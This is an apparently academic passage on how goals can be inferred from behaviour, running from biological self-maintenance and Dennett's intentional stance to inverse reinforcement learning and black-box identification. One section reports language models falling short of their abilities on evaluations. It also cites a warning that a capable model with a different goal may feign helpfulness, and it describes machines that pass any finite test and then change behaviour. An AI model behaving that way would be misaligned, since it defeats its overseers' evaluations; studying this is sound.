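Unlike the feedback diagram, the closure diagram includes the processes that maintain the liver and pancreas. It also gives a reason for controlling glucose, which is that doing so helps keep the animal alive. If so, a reading outside the normal range is not always an error, just as a fever may be a useful response to infection. Bich and colleagues cite a study in which continuous monitoring showed that people with normal results on standard tests could have prediabetic or diabetic glucose levels for a significant part of the time.

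Bich and colleagues' claim that closure explains everything feedback explains, and more, is less secure. They point out that high blood sugar can raise glucagon in diabetes, although the simple feedback loop predicts that glucagon will fall. One cause is the loss of beta cells, which normally restrain the alpha cells next to them. But an engineer could add this restraint to the feedback diagram, and Bich and colleagues accept that new findings can enrich such diagrams. They also offer their own diagram as a proof of concept, not as a mathematical model that predicts glucose levels. The example gives more support to their account of the purpose of glucose control than to a claim that closure predicts glucose levels more accurately.

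### Tracing what maintains what

Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a glucose sensor and a pump that together adjust their insulin automatically. Suppose one of these devices worked as well as a healthy pancreas. An experimenter who recorded only meals, exercise and blood sugar would get the same table for its wearer as for someone with a healthy pancreas. Yet the body maintains the pancreas, while the pump's batteries, spare parts and insulin come from factories. Glucose can be controlled in the same way with or without closure, so a record of that control cannot show whether closure is present.

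A longer record with more variables might help show whether the box maintains itself. If a box takes in raw materials and runs for 50 years without being serviced, something inside is probably repairing it. But the box might contain a repair robot and a large stock of spares, with nothing to repair the robot. The record would not show which parts maintained which.

To find out whether a system maintains itself, a biologist has to trace materials inside it and test how its parts depend on each other. She might feed an animal amino acids containing a rare isotope and later look for the isotope in its enzymes and organs. She might also stop one part from working and see which others deteriorate. She has to observe the system for long enough, because a part can keep working for some time after the process that renews it has stopped.

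Ashby made feedback disappear by recording the difference and sum of two quantities, which raises the question of whether closure could disappear in the same way. A defender can reply that a constraint must be a material structure that stays intact during a process, so the difference between two readings does not qualify. But the investigator must then identify the structures before looking for closure among them, and Bich and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries of a regulatory subsystem can be hard to draw.

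### Flames and self-copying chemicals

A candle flame melts wax and turns it into vapour, which burns. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air, so the flame helps maintain the conditions it needs. Villalobos and Ward deny that the flame burns wax *in order to* preserve itself, and they think living things do not act for that purpose either.

Mossio and colleagues can exclude the flame while keeping the organism because they require a self-maintaining system to be differentiated, with distinct structures that contribute in different ways. Bich and colleagues add that physical structures that maintain themselves depend mostly on outside conditions and form again whenever those conditions return. A candle flame, for example, does not make its own wick or wax. Mossio and Bich are more cautious, noting that researchers disagree about whether such structures constrain themselves. They accept that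 if any do, goals exist outside biology.

*On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) raises a similar problem, arguing that autocatalysis, in which a chemical speeds up its own production, fits the definition of autopoiesis but has no goal. A defender could exclude a single chemical in a test tube by requiring a self-made boundary, or several different constraints that maintain one another. But Nagel's defenders also added conditions to exclude pendulums, and Bedau kept finding other systems that met the conditions without having goals. Someone who requires different constraints also needs to explain why a division of labour should turn self-maintenance into a goal.

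### Goals that do harm

Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. If an organism's goal is to maintain itself, it is hard to see how spawning can be one of its goals. In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011), Saborido, Mossio and Moreno answer that parent and offspring can together form a self-maintaining system that lasts longer than either. This works reasonably well for salmon, but not for a smoker who crosses town at midnight to buy cigarettes. She will try another shop if the first is closed, so her behaviour is persistent and plastic, but it does nothing to maintain her or her children. Her craving may exploit mechanisms that normally help to keep her alive, which would explain why she has the goal, but she would still have it.

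In *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969), the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutant *E. coli* that cannot use the sugar galactose still swim towards it. On the self-maintenance view, their behaviour has failed because it gets them no food. But an observer still needs to know that they are heading for galactose to predict where they will go.

Bich has since concluded that closure is too narrow a basis for biological goals, because it covers only how a system produces and replaces its parts. He now bases these goals on regulation, a living system's ability to control its internal processes and behaviour in ways that maintain it. This better explains why a bacterium swims, but the smoker is still a problem, because the control has to serve self-maintenance.

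Nahas ties goals even less closely to survival. He argues that an organism pursues a way of life, made up of many goal-directed activities that fit together over its life cycle. On this view, spawning is as much a part of a salmon's way of life as feeding. He thinks theories based on closure explain how intrinsic purpose is physically possible but take too narrow a view of what goals there are. He builds on an approach that treats agency as observable, which makes behaviour important evidence again.

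### The missile's goal

Mossio and Bich allow that artefacts have purposes, but they call a knife's purpose extrinsic because it comes from a designer or user and is not the knife's own continued existence. The same is true of a guided missile, which destroys itself when it succeeds.

A missile that came together by accident is an awkward case for this view. It would have no designer or user, and it would not maintain itself, so it would have neither kind of purpose. But it would chase a ship exactly as a manufactured missile does, and the captain would have good reason to treat his ship as its target. Bich can reply that the captain needs to know only about the missile's "directionality", his term for convergence on a final state. He reserves "goal" for systems whose existence depends on the effects of their activity. His definition is consistent, but it puts the missile in the same class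 as a marble in a bowl, and explaining the difference between those two was a large part of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's aim.

### Does guidance come from outside?

Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, reject the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purposes. They trace it to Aristotle, who thought that animals and plants, unlike beds and coats, have their own source of change. On their view, guidance always comes from a larger field around the thing it guides. A torpedo's electronics move its rudder, but they contain no information about the target ship's location until sound arrives from the ship. Likewise, a young sunflower has the genes and tissues it needs to turn, and even an internal daily rhythm, but it stops moving from east to west in a greenhouse with a fixed light.

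Embryos are a harder case, because they seem to develop from within. Babcock and McShea argue that chemical gradients extending across many cells guide this process. Genes cannot guide it, they argue, because no cell contains a map of the future backbone. Without the gradients, each cell would be like a self-driving car with no map or satellite signal and every turn programmed in advance. The gradients are inside the embryo, but Babcock and McShea count them as external because they surround the cells they guide. They add that natural selection, acting through the environment, shaped the gradients. They even treat a person's intention to buy bread as external, because it surrounds and steers her conscious thoughts.

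These answers use the word "external" very loosely. The intention is outside the thoughts but inside the person, and the person is the one who wants bread. Past selection also differs from the sunlight on a sunflower, because it can't correct an embryo that starts to go wrong today.

A defender of intrinsic purpose can add that a field guides only something equipped to use it. A sucrose gradient surrounds grains of sand as well as bacteria, but only the bacteria respond by swimming. Babcock and McShea discuss an organism that moves towards light at one stage of life and away from it at another because a gene has switched. They count the moving organism and the switch as separate goal-directed systems, the first guided by the light and the second probably by a chemical field in the body. Yet the light is the same at both stages. Its position determines which direction is "towards", but whether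 the organism goes that way depends on its internal state.

The externalists have since extended and softened their position. *Teleology and function in non-living nature* (2023) disputes the assumption that only living things have goals and functions. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, argue that researchers need not choose between internal and external processes as the source of goals.

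The two sides would run different experiments on the sunflower. One can test for guidance from outside by moving the lamp and watching the plant. Testing whether turning helps to maintain the plant would require tying some stems in place, comparing their growth with that of plants free to turn, and tracing how the extra light contributes to new leaves and stem.

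## The view that a goal is the best description of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system could have goals without maintaining itself or being guided by a field. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he introduced the idea of a system whose behaviour people can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

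Dennett held that beliefs and desires are objective, but that an observer can detect them only by using a certain strategy for predicting behaviour, and can confirm them only by seeing how well the strategy works. He was trying to avoid a choice between two other views. In the first, having a belief is like having a virus, a fact about what is inside the person, about which outsiders can make good guesses. Okasha thinks of both measles and goals this way. In the second, having a belief is like having style, and whether someone has it depends on who is judging.

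### Three ways to predict a system

Someone who takes what Dennett called the physical stance predicts a thing's behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics, while someone who takes the design stance assumes it will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at it, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. If someone filled the clock with liquid helium, they would need physics to predict what it would do.

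An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This is often the only practical way to play against a chess computer. Dozens of moves may be legal, but perhaps half a dozen are any good, and an opponent who assumes that the computer wants to win can ignore the rest.

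A goal has to give the observer predictions that she couldn't get just as easily without it. Dennett considered the lectern in the room where he was speaking. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and so correctly predict that it won't move. He excluded the lectern because everyone already knew that it would stay put, and the beliefs and desires were made up to fit.

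The intentional stance suits heater F better than heater S, because assuming that a heater wants a 20-degree room gives the wrong prediction for S when a window opens. But each heater also follows a one-line rule, and an engineer who knows the rule can predict the heater's behaviour without assuming a goal.

Dennett was willing to grant a thermostat a few very thin beliefs and desires. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, also required the goal to unite behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and Bennett didn't find it credible that one physiological mechanism would cover all and only those behaviours. Heater F would not meet this condition, because its one-line rule already covers everything it does to warm the room.

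### The Martian objection

If an engineer can predict a thermostat's behaviour without attributing a goal to it, perhaps a clever enough observer could predict ours in the same way. Robert Nozick put this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from the motions of particles. If a system has goals only when goals are the best available way to predict it, people would have goals when other people predict their behaviour but not when the Martians do.

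Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone dial. But countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. The pattern these movements share is that each places an order for 500 shares.

In another of Dennett's examples, an Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She learns that someone will be home within the hour with the boss, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian could make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and would be baffled by the Earthling's success. Dennett concluded that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but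 that how well it works on a given system is an objective fact.

The Martians could answer this objection by using physics to calculate what would have happened if the broker had moved his fingers differently, and so find the pattern. But they would still need a way to group the movements that count as the same order, and it is hard to see how they could do that without mentioning what the broker was trying to buy.

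On Dennett's view, if attributing a goal to a system predicts its behaviour well, opening the casing can't show that the system never had that goal, though it may improve an observer's predictions. Okasha looked for an inner state that represents the goal, whereas Dennett started from successful prediction and counted an inner state as a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour. He thought brains probably contain states that roughly match people's beliefs, but he regarded this as a separate claim, which could be false even if the pattern in behaviour was real. A missile that came together by accident would therefore have a target, as the ship's captain supposes.

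### Agent or device?

*True Believers* gives no formula for deciding which of two descriptions predicts better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, supplied one. They describe a system in two ways, using only its inputs and outputs. A "device" follows a rule that gives an output for each situation. An "agent" chooses the outputs that best serve some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. If the two descriptions are equally likely at the start, then

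*P*(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

where *A* is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the agents under consideration, and *D* is its probability averaged over all the devices. The averaging is there to stop the devices from winning too easily. A large enough collection of rules will include one that fits almost any record, but that rule has only a tiny share of the average.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices respond only to what is directly in front of them (six possibilities) and to their own last move (four), which makes 24 situations. Four possible moves in each situation give about 280 trillion possible rules, compared with only four goals, one for each balloon.

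In one run the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The agent description gave this path a probability of about 1 in 82,000, and the device description about 1 in 77 million. The first probability is about 940 times the second, so *P*(agent) is about 0.999. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description gave the path the higher probability, by a much larger factor. A trip to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still favoured the agent description because that balloon was hard to reach.

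Some other results are less reassuring. The formula gave a 92 per cent probability that a hundred random moves came from a device, although neither description fitted them well, because it assumes that one of the two must be right. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall also came out as a device, but none of the four goals involved walls. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's assumptions, and call the probability subjective.

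They also discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics gives a better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, the goal is by far the better description. A mechanical description of the network that picks its moves would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" takes four words.

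### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better than chance a particular goal predicts behaviour. In their simplest case, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese doesn't specify how good it is at getting any. They therefore consider cheese-seekers at every level of success and assume that each one's behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. The level that best predicts this mouse is, naturally, 80 per cent. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual move, minus the logarithm of the probability by chance:

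0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because an observer who knows where the cheese is can predict the mouse's choice perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to distinguish the two could put a minus sign on the score of the mouse that runs away.

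Finding the right goal is harder than scoring a given one. Another experiment used systems that were optimal at reaching a target area in a small grid, and widened the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because it became easier to reach by accident. But when the algorithm could search for whichever goal fitted best, the score stayed high, because each system headed for the nearest part of the target and so appeared to have only those squares as its goal. A defender of Dennett can reply that the two goals predict different behaviour once someone blocks the nearest squares, but the original record contains no such test.

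Means and ends are hard to tell apart by observing behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's choices are connected with a later outcome only through an intermediate state, the system must appear at least as directed at that state as at the outcome. If everything a saver does for her retirement passes through her bank balance, their method will score her at least as highly for wanting a certain balance as for wanting a comfortable old age.

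The score also depends on which variables the experimenter considers as possible goals. Every deterministic system gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the experimenter has to exclude the system's own actions. If she also excludes something that is one of the system's goals, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a low score does not prove that a system lacks goals.

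### Ability and effort in language models

A system may fail because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

score = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

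One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10 per cent. Suppose picking blocks at random gives an average height of 14 centimetres, and a model's abilities would allow 17. If the model builds a tower of 16 centimetres, it scores two-thirds. To estimate the abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on separate parts of the task, such as finding the height of a single block. They then simulated how well it would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it had separately.

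The tests used models available in March and April 2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring it up to its full ability. The models ranked in much the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait.

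The score covers only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model's training may also have taught it to keep its answers short or to finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once may be serving one of those goals very well.

Researchers worry more about the opposite mistake of taking good behaviour as proof that a system has the intended goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes weaker evidence of a system's goals as the system becomes more capable, because a system with a different goal may behave helpfully as a means to that goal. Dennett's test can distinguish such a system from one with the intended goal if the two would act differently in some situation, but an evaluator may never produce that situation.

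*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition, also finds problems with looking for goals inside models, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Dennett had considered the possibility that our status as believers is in the eye of the beholder, and he meant his reply to the Martians to rule it out.

### A goal for every box

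In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) suppose that a theorist knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs. The theorist then looks for a goal and a set of beliefs about the system's surroundings, true or false, that would make this behaviour ideal.

McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one such reading, though it may be trivial. If the system is deterministic, there is even a reading on which its actual behaviour is the only ideal one. This reading attributes to the system a belief that any departure from what it does would make success impossible. Dennett's lectern and Ashby's box with the outputs f, g, h and j can both be read this way. A system that acts partly at random can't be, because if a mixture of two behaviours is ideal, each of them must also be ideal by itself.

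McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, because it means that no special feature of behaviour distinguishes agents from other systems. Orseau and colleagues could answer that they ask how probable the behaviour is under plausible goals, and that a goal designed to fit one lectern deserves very little weight, but the observer supplies those weights. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that the missing piece involves limits on memory and computation.

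The same behaviour can fit different combinations of beliefs and goals. Suppose a system's first step has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and leaving it in place X, and a 10 per cent chance of failing and leaving it in place Y. The system can't tell which has happened. One move would bring a second success in X, and a different move would bring a first success in Y. If the goal is to succeed at least once, the system should make the move that suits Y, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer who sees only this move could just as well say that the system is certain it is in Y. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) contains the general theorem that one can always treat such a system as updating its beliefs on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded.

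Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also ask whether a system is consistent with being interpreted as a rational agent. They apply the test to the system's internal dynamics, so it requires information that a sealed box doesn't provide.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Scheffler's cat at the mousehole might have been after a mouse or a bird. Computer scientists have worked out how far this ambiguity extends. They usually represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, or to each action in each state, and assume that the system tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal.

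In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives the condition under which a reward that depends only on the state fits a system's behaviour. In every state, the system's action must lead to expected future reward at least as high as that of any other available action. If the reward is the same everywhere, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour meets the condition. A constant reward therefore fits every observable system, including inanimate objects such as a lectern.

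How often a system makes each mistake shows how strongly it prefers the better action, but this is not enough to determine its reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studied systems that usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. Suppose there are ten states with four possible actions in each, so the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The behaviour supplies four probabilities for each state, but these must add up to 1, so only three are independent. The behaviour therefore supplies only 30 independent numbers, which is too few to determine the 40 rewards.

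The ten missing numbers are the values of being in each state, including everything that is likely to follow. Cao and colleagues proved that for any choice of these values, there is a reward function that produces exactly the same behaviour. The record can show that a system strongly prefers one action, but not whether the reward comes from the action itself or from the state it leads to.

### A box that turns towards light

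So far the observer has assumed that the system is at least roughly rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It divides an account of behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the rewards into actions, well or badly. The observer sees only the actions and has to infer both.

Take a sealed box on wheels that always turns towards the brighter side of the room. At least three accounts fit it.

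| Account of the box | Reward for turning to the light | Reward for turning away | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wants light and is rational | 1 | 0 | takes the highest reward | turns to the light |
| It hates light and is perversely irrational | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest reward | turns to the light |
| It wants nothing | 0 | 0 | ignores rewards and follows a fixed rule | turns to the light |

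An experimenter can move the lamp, add a second one or put up a mirror, and all three accounts will make the same prediction each time. Letting the box learn from experience doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because one can treat its whole history as part of its present state.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the account of the irrational box, though it sounds absurd, can't be rejected as needlessly complicated if an account's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The programs for the light-lover and the light-hater differ by little more than two minus signs. The program for the box that wants nothing needs only the rule "turn towards the brighter side", which the other two programs must contain in some form.

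The same reasoning covers much more complicated systems. A program for a sensible account contains a reward and a planner, and running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour. A few more lines turn that behaviour into a fixed rule with no goal. The account without a goal is therefore never much longer than the simplest account of any kind. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account of a human being is probably much longer, because it must specify each bias exactly. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account must include that difference as a bias, whereas a fixed rule needs only what people actually pay.

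The result holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol. The claim that sensible accounts of people are more complex is a conjecture that has arguments behind it but has not been proved.

Orseau and colleagues had run into part of the same problem. If a device can be any computer program, one possible device works out what an agent would do and then does it. Describing an agent as a device then makes the description longer by only a fixed amount, however sophisticated the agent is. They suggested reducing this problem by penalising programs that take a long time to run.

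Dennett has a simpler answer to the account without a goal. If the shortest way to predict a Go program is to work out what would help it win, then it has the goal of winning. A fixed rule to do whatever a player who wanted to win would do is still stated in terms of that goal. This answer is weaker for the light box, whose rule is as short as its goal, but Dennett could accept that the box, like the thermostat, barely has a goal.

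### How much more tests can settle

Testing a system in several environments narrows down its goals. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer who watches a system pursue the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments can work out those rewards, except for a constant added to all of them. The observer can also do this in one environment by watching the system act with two different degrees of patience about future rewards. A new environment changes where an action leads but not the immediate reward for taking it, so the observer can begin to separate the two.

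The light box's goal might be warmth rather than light. Ordinary lamps give off both, but an experimenter could put a cool lamp on one side of the room and a dark radiator on the other. If the box turns to the lamp, warmth alone can't be its goal. But no arrangement of lamps and radiators can distinguish a box that likes light from one that hates light and perversely turns towards it, because the two respond identically to everything. Cao and colleagues' theorem rules out the second box only because it assumes that the system tends to choose what is better for it.

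Dennett made a similar assumption openly. His rule was to attribute to a system the desires it *ought* to have, assuming perfect rationality at first and relaxing that assumption only as the evidence requires. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and think people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and when they are mistaken. They hold that no amount of observation could supply these assumptions. If they are right, the success of the intentional stance can't rule out the account in which the box hates light, because an observer who adopted that account would predict the box's behaviour equally well.

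Dennett could reply that the two accounts describe the same fact in different words. If a box would turn to the light in every possible circumstance, it is unclear what it would mean to say that the box secretly hates light. He also accepted that two quite different interpretations of a person might sometimes work equally well, and that there would then be no fact about which is right.

Dennett expected such ambiguity to be rare in practice. A thermostat's "beliefs" could as easily be about the water in a tank or the speed of a train, since the same mechanism would control either if someone connected it differently. Dennett imagined giving it an eye to spot shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do and fewer ways to interpret it. Following the computer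 scientist John McCarthy, he compared this to deciphering a coded message, where a longer message makes it less likely that two unrelated decodings both make sense.

That helps to choose between interpretations that assume the system is rational. But reversing both the goal and the planner predicts the same behaviour, however much of it is observed. This mattered to Armstrong and Mindermann because they wanted machines to learn what people want in order to help them, and two accounts that predict the same behaviour can have opposite implications for how to help. An owner who wanted to be kind to the light box would put it by the window if its goal was light, and in a cupboard if its goal was darkness.

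Sometimes two sensible accounts of a person's goals fit the same behaviour. A smoker who crosses town at midnight for cigarettes may want to smoke, or she may want to quit and be failing. If she throws the rest of the packet away in the morning, that could reflect her real wish or a passing fit of guilt. A friend who has watched her do both for years can predict her behaviour very well and still not know whether giving her a cigarette would help her do what she wants.

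## Can a longer series of tests identify the machine?

McGregor and colleagues imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs, but no experimenter knows this. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) defines a black box as a system about which an observer can have no information, apart from hypotheses, beyond a finite list of observed inputs and outputs. Two machines that could have produced the same list may still behave differently later, and an observer who saw the difference might attribute different goals to them.

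Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, studied this problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), published the same year as Ashby's *Introduction*. His machines are determinate, like the ones in Ashby's tables, and have a finite number of states, each with a particular output.

### A machine that waits

Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, although a further test would tell the two apart.

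Suppose someone tests heater F for 1,000 steps. A manufacturer could build another heater that contains a copy of F's controls and a counter. It does whatever F would do for the first 1,000 steps, then aims for 12 degrees instead of 20. The experimenter can't tell the two heaters apart from the record, because they haven't yet behaved differently. Continuing the test to step 2,000 will expose this second heater, but not one that switches at step 2,001. However long the test is, some heater of this kind would pass it, though a longer test would expose that heater too.

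Moore also considered experiments on several identical copies of a machine, all starting in the same state. The difficulty remains, because the counter only has to run longer than the longest test on any one copy.

The impostor needs more states than F because its state includes the count. If F's controls have ten states, the impostor has more than 10,000. An experimenter who somehow knew that the box had at most 100 states could rule out the impostor.

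### Knowing the number of states

Moore showed that a limit of this kind can make identification possible. The experimenter has to know how many states the machine has and what its inputs and outputs are. The machine must be able to get from any state to any other, and any two states must give different outputs for at least one series of inputs. A finite experiment can then identify the machine, apart from the names of its states.

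If some states do respond alike, the experimenter can still identify the machine up to equivalence. Two machines are equivalent if every state of each has a counterpart in the other that would give the same outputs for any sequence of inputs. Being able to get from state to state matters more than being able to tell states apart, because the experimenter can't go back to what Ashby called an inaccessible state and try another input there.

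A small case shows why the experiment ends. A box with two inputs, two outputs and four states has a table of next states with eight cells, each with four possible entries. Each state also shows one of two outputs, so there are 4⁸ × 2⁴, or 1,048,576, possible tables. The box could start in any of its four states, which makes 4,194,304 candidates.

The experimenter picks two candidates that would eventually behave differently and applies the shortest series of inputs that would make them differ. This series never has more than six inputs, because two four-state machines have only eight states between them and each extra input that helps must split some group of states that looked alike until then. The result eliminates at least one of the two candidates. The experimenter then works out what state each surviving candidate would now be in and repeats the process with another pair, until all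 the survivors would behave alike for ever. At worst this takes about 25 million inputs, but it usually takes far fewer because most results eliminate many candidates at once.

Some machines need very long tests. For example, a lock with two buttons might open only after one particular series of 20 presses. It needs only 21 states to keep track of how much of the series the user has got right. But there are 1,048,576 possible series, and each press completes at most one that the tester hasn't tried, so at one press a second the test could take 12 days. With 41 states and a series of 40 presses, it could take about 35,000 years. A heater with such a lock inside could behave like F until the weather happened to follow one particular pattern.

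The limit on the number of states has to come from what Ashby called borrowed knowledge. The record can't supply it, because a machine with more states could always fit the same record and behave differently later. Counting the machine's parts gives a limit, but often one too high to be useful. A row of 64 two-position switches might fit in a matchbox, but it has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states. Used as a counter that advances once a second, it could delay a change of behaviour for more than 580 billion years.

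### What a test can erase

Even with a complete table, the experimenter may not be able to work out what state the box was in when he began. Moore proved that this can happen in a machine whose states are all distinguishable from one another. One example is a box with one lamp and two buttons.

| State | Lamp | Next state after the red button | Next state after the blue button |
|---|---|---|---|
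| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

Suppose the experimenter knows this table and finds the lamp off. The box must be in state A, B or C. If he presses red, A and C both lead to D, and no later test can show which of the two the box was in. If he presses blue, A and B both lead to C, and he can no longer tell those two apart. With two copies of the box in the same state, he could press red on one and blue on the other and work out which state they had started in.

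This matters for goals because a system may store its goal in its state, as heater F does with the setting on its dial. An animal's current aim may also be part of its state. If we released a mouse to find out whether a crouching cat was hunting one, we might give the cat an aim it didn't have before.

### The Ashby Box

In the 1960s Ashby built a small device that let his students at the University of Illinois experience the problem first-hand. Thomas Fischer and Andrei Cretu describe it in a chapter of Gómez-Venegas's *Frictions* (2023). The device is an aluminium box with two switches and two lamps, which give four possible inputs and four possible outputs. Flipping a switch also changes the box's hidden state, so the same switch positions can light different lamps at different times.

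The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, Ashby's colleague there, said that Ashby gave the box to some graduate students and told them to work out by morning how it behaved. At six o'clock they were still filling in tables, "pale and green". Ashby then told them that there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities, and they relaxed.

The box's successive owners kept its mechanism secret, so Fischer and Cretu tried to infer the number of hidden states from von Foerster's figure. At any moment, the box matches each of four switch patterns to one of four lamp patterns, which it can do in 4⁴, or 256, ways. If each hidden state can have any of these 256 mappings, 52 states give 256⁵², or about 1.7 × 10¹²⁵, possibilities. Telephone exchanges commonly used a rotary switch with 52 positions, and Ashby had used stepping switches in the homeostat. Fischer and Cretu built two working imitations with random wiring, one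 around a 52-position switch and the other around a 26-position switch. They found both as hard to predict as the original, but chose not to open the original to compare.

Their inference is reasonable but uncertain. Von Foerster also said that the box had four inner states, which does not fit his figure. Four states and four inputs allow only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible tables, even if any state may lead to any other.

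The number of possibilities, even one like 10¹²⁶, is a poor guide to how long a test must be. Suppose the box does contain a wheel with 52 positions that moves on one place at each change of the switches, and the students know this. They need to find out only which lamps light at each position under each of the four switch patterns, which takes 52 × 4, or 208, readings. If they change the switches in a suitable order, sometimes flipping both at once, they can take all the readings in four turns of the wheel. At five seconds a reading, they would finish in under 18 minutes.

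Without the hint, students who knew only that the box had 52 states would have about 10⁴⁸² possible tables to consider, because any state might lead to any other. They could still discover the wheel by chance, because if they flipped one switch back and forth, the lamps would repeat the same pattern every 52 flips.

But they couldn't be sure that the pattern would continue. *The Ashby box as situated object within context* (Xu and Bacon, 2025) discusses a hand-held version that Fischer later made with Hengjie Li. It has two switches and two lights but runs on a microcontroller. Someone could turn it into Moore's impostor by adding only a few lines of code, so that it imitates a wheel for the first 10,000 flips and then does something else.

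In *Learning the Ashby Box* (2019), Cretu set out to build an artificial observer that could learn to control the box. He argues that the observer has to construct, take apart and reconstruct its own way of working as it interacts with the box, and he presents an algorithm for doing this without supervision. He thinks Ashby may have meant the box as an example of the environment an "artificial brain" would have to operate in.

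Controlling a box is a different task from identifying it. To keep one lamp lit, a controller needs to know only one suitable switch pattern for each position of the wheel, not the results of all four. Even complete knowledge may not be enough for control. If the wiring is random, then at nearly a third of the positions no switch pattern will light both lamps. Ashby had already noticed that an operator of a larger black box, which he finished in 1954, often couldn't produce the lamp pattern he wanted.

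### A table for every history

A box could also imitate another machine by storing a list of answers. For example, a thermostat might read either "cold" or "warm" once a minute. If it turns the heat on after "cold" and off after "warm", a table with two rows describes it completely.

An imitator could instead look up the whole series of readings so far. There are two possible histories after one reading, four after two and eight after three. To cover every history of up to 20 readings, the table needs

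2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2²⁰ = 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150 entries

Half of these entries turn the heater on, because half of the histories end in "cold". For 20 minutes, no series of readings will distinguish the imitator from the thermostat.

The philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to attack the view that a system is intelligent in conversation if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By intelligence, he meant having thought or reason.

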